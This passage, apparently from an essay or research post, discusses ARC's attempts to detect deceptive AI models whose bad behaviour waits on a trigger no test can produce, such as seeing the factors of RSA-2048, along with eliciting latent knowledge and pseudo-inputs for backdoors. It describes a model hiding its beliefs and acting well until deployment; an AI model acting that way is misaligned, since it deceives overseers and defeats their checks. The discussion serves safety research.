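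The factors of RSA-2048 are the hardest case. If both have 1,024 bits, a random prime of that length has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰⁵ of being one of them. Any distribution that an adversary can write today will therefore give the trigger a negligible probability, and even a perfect estimate of the risk from this trigger will be close to zero. Training on the logarithm of the failure probability wouldn't solve this, because any other way to fail, even one with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, would dominate the gradient.

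ARC accepts that such distributions can't reveal every deceptive model. It responds that the estimate should model the inputs "as well as the AI system" does. If the AI system assigns a 10% probability to seeing the factors during its deployment, the estimate should use 10% instead of 10⁻³⁰⁵.

The former researcher replies that this requires extracting a belief that the model may be trying to hide. ARC has long worked on that problem under the name "eliciting latent knowledge", and it remains unsolved. The belief may also appear only when the model is planning, so tracing probabilities through the network for a whole distribution of inputs may be the wrong way to find it. This objection seems right, and ARC has not worked out an answer.

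Pseudo-inputs avoid part of the difficulty. A developer who found the part of the network that checks the factors could train the model to behave well when the check succeeds, however unlikely that is. The backdoor experiments suggest that this can work for planted keywords. Nobody has shown that it works for a trigger generated by the model itself, possibly in a form that makes the check hard to find.
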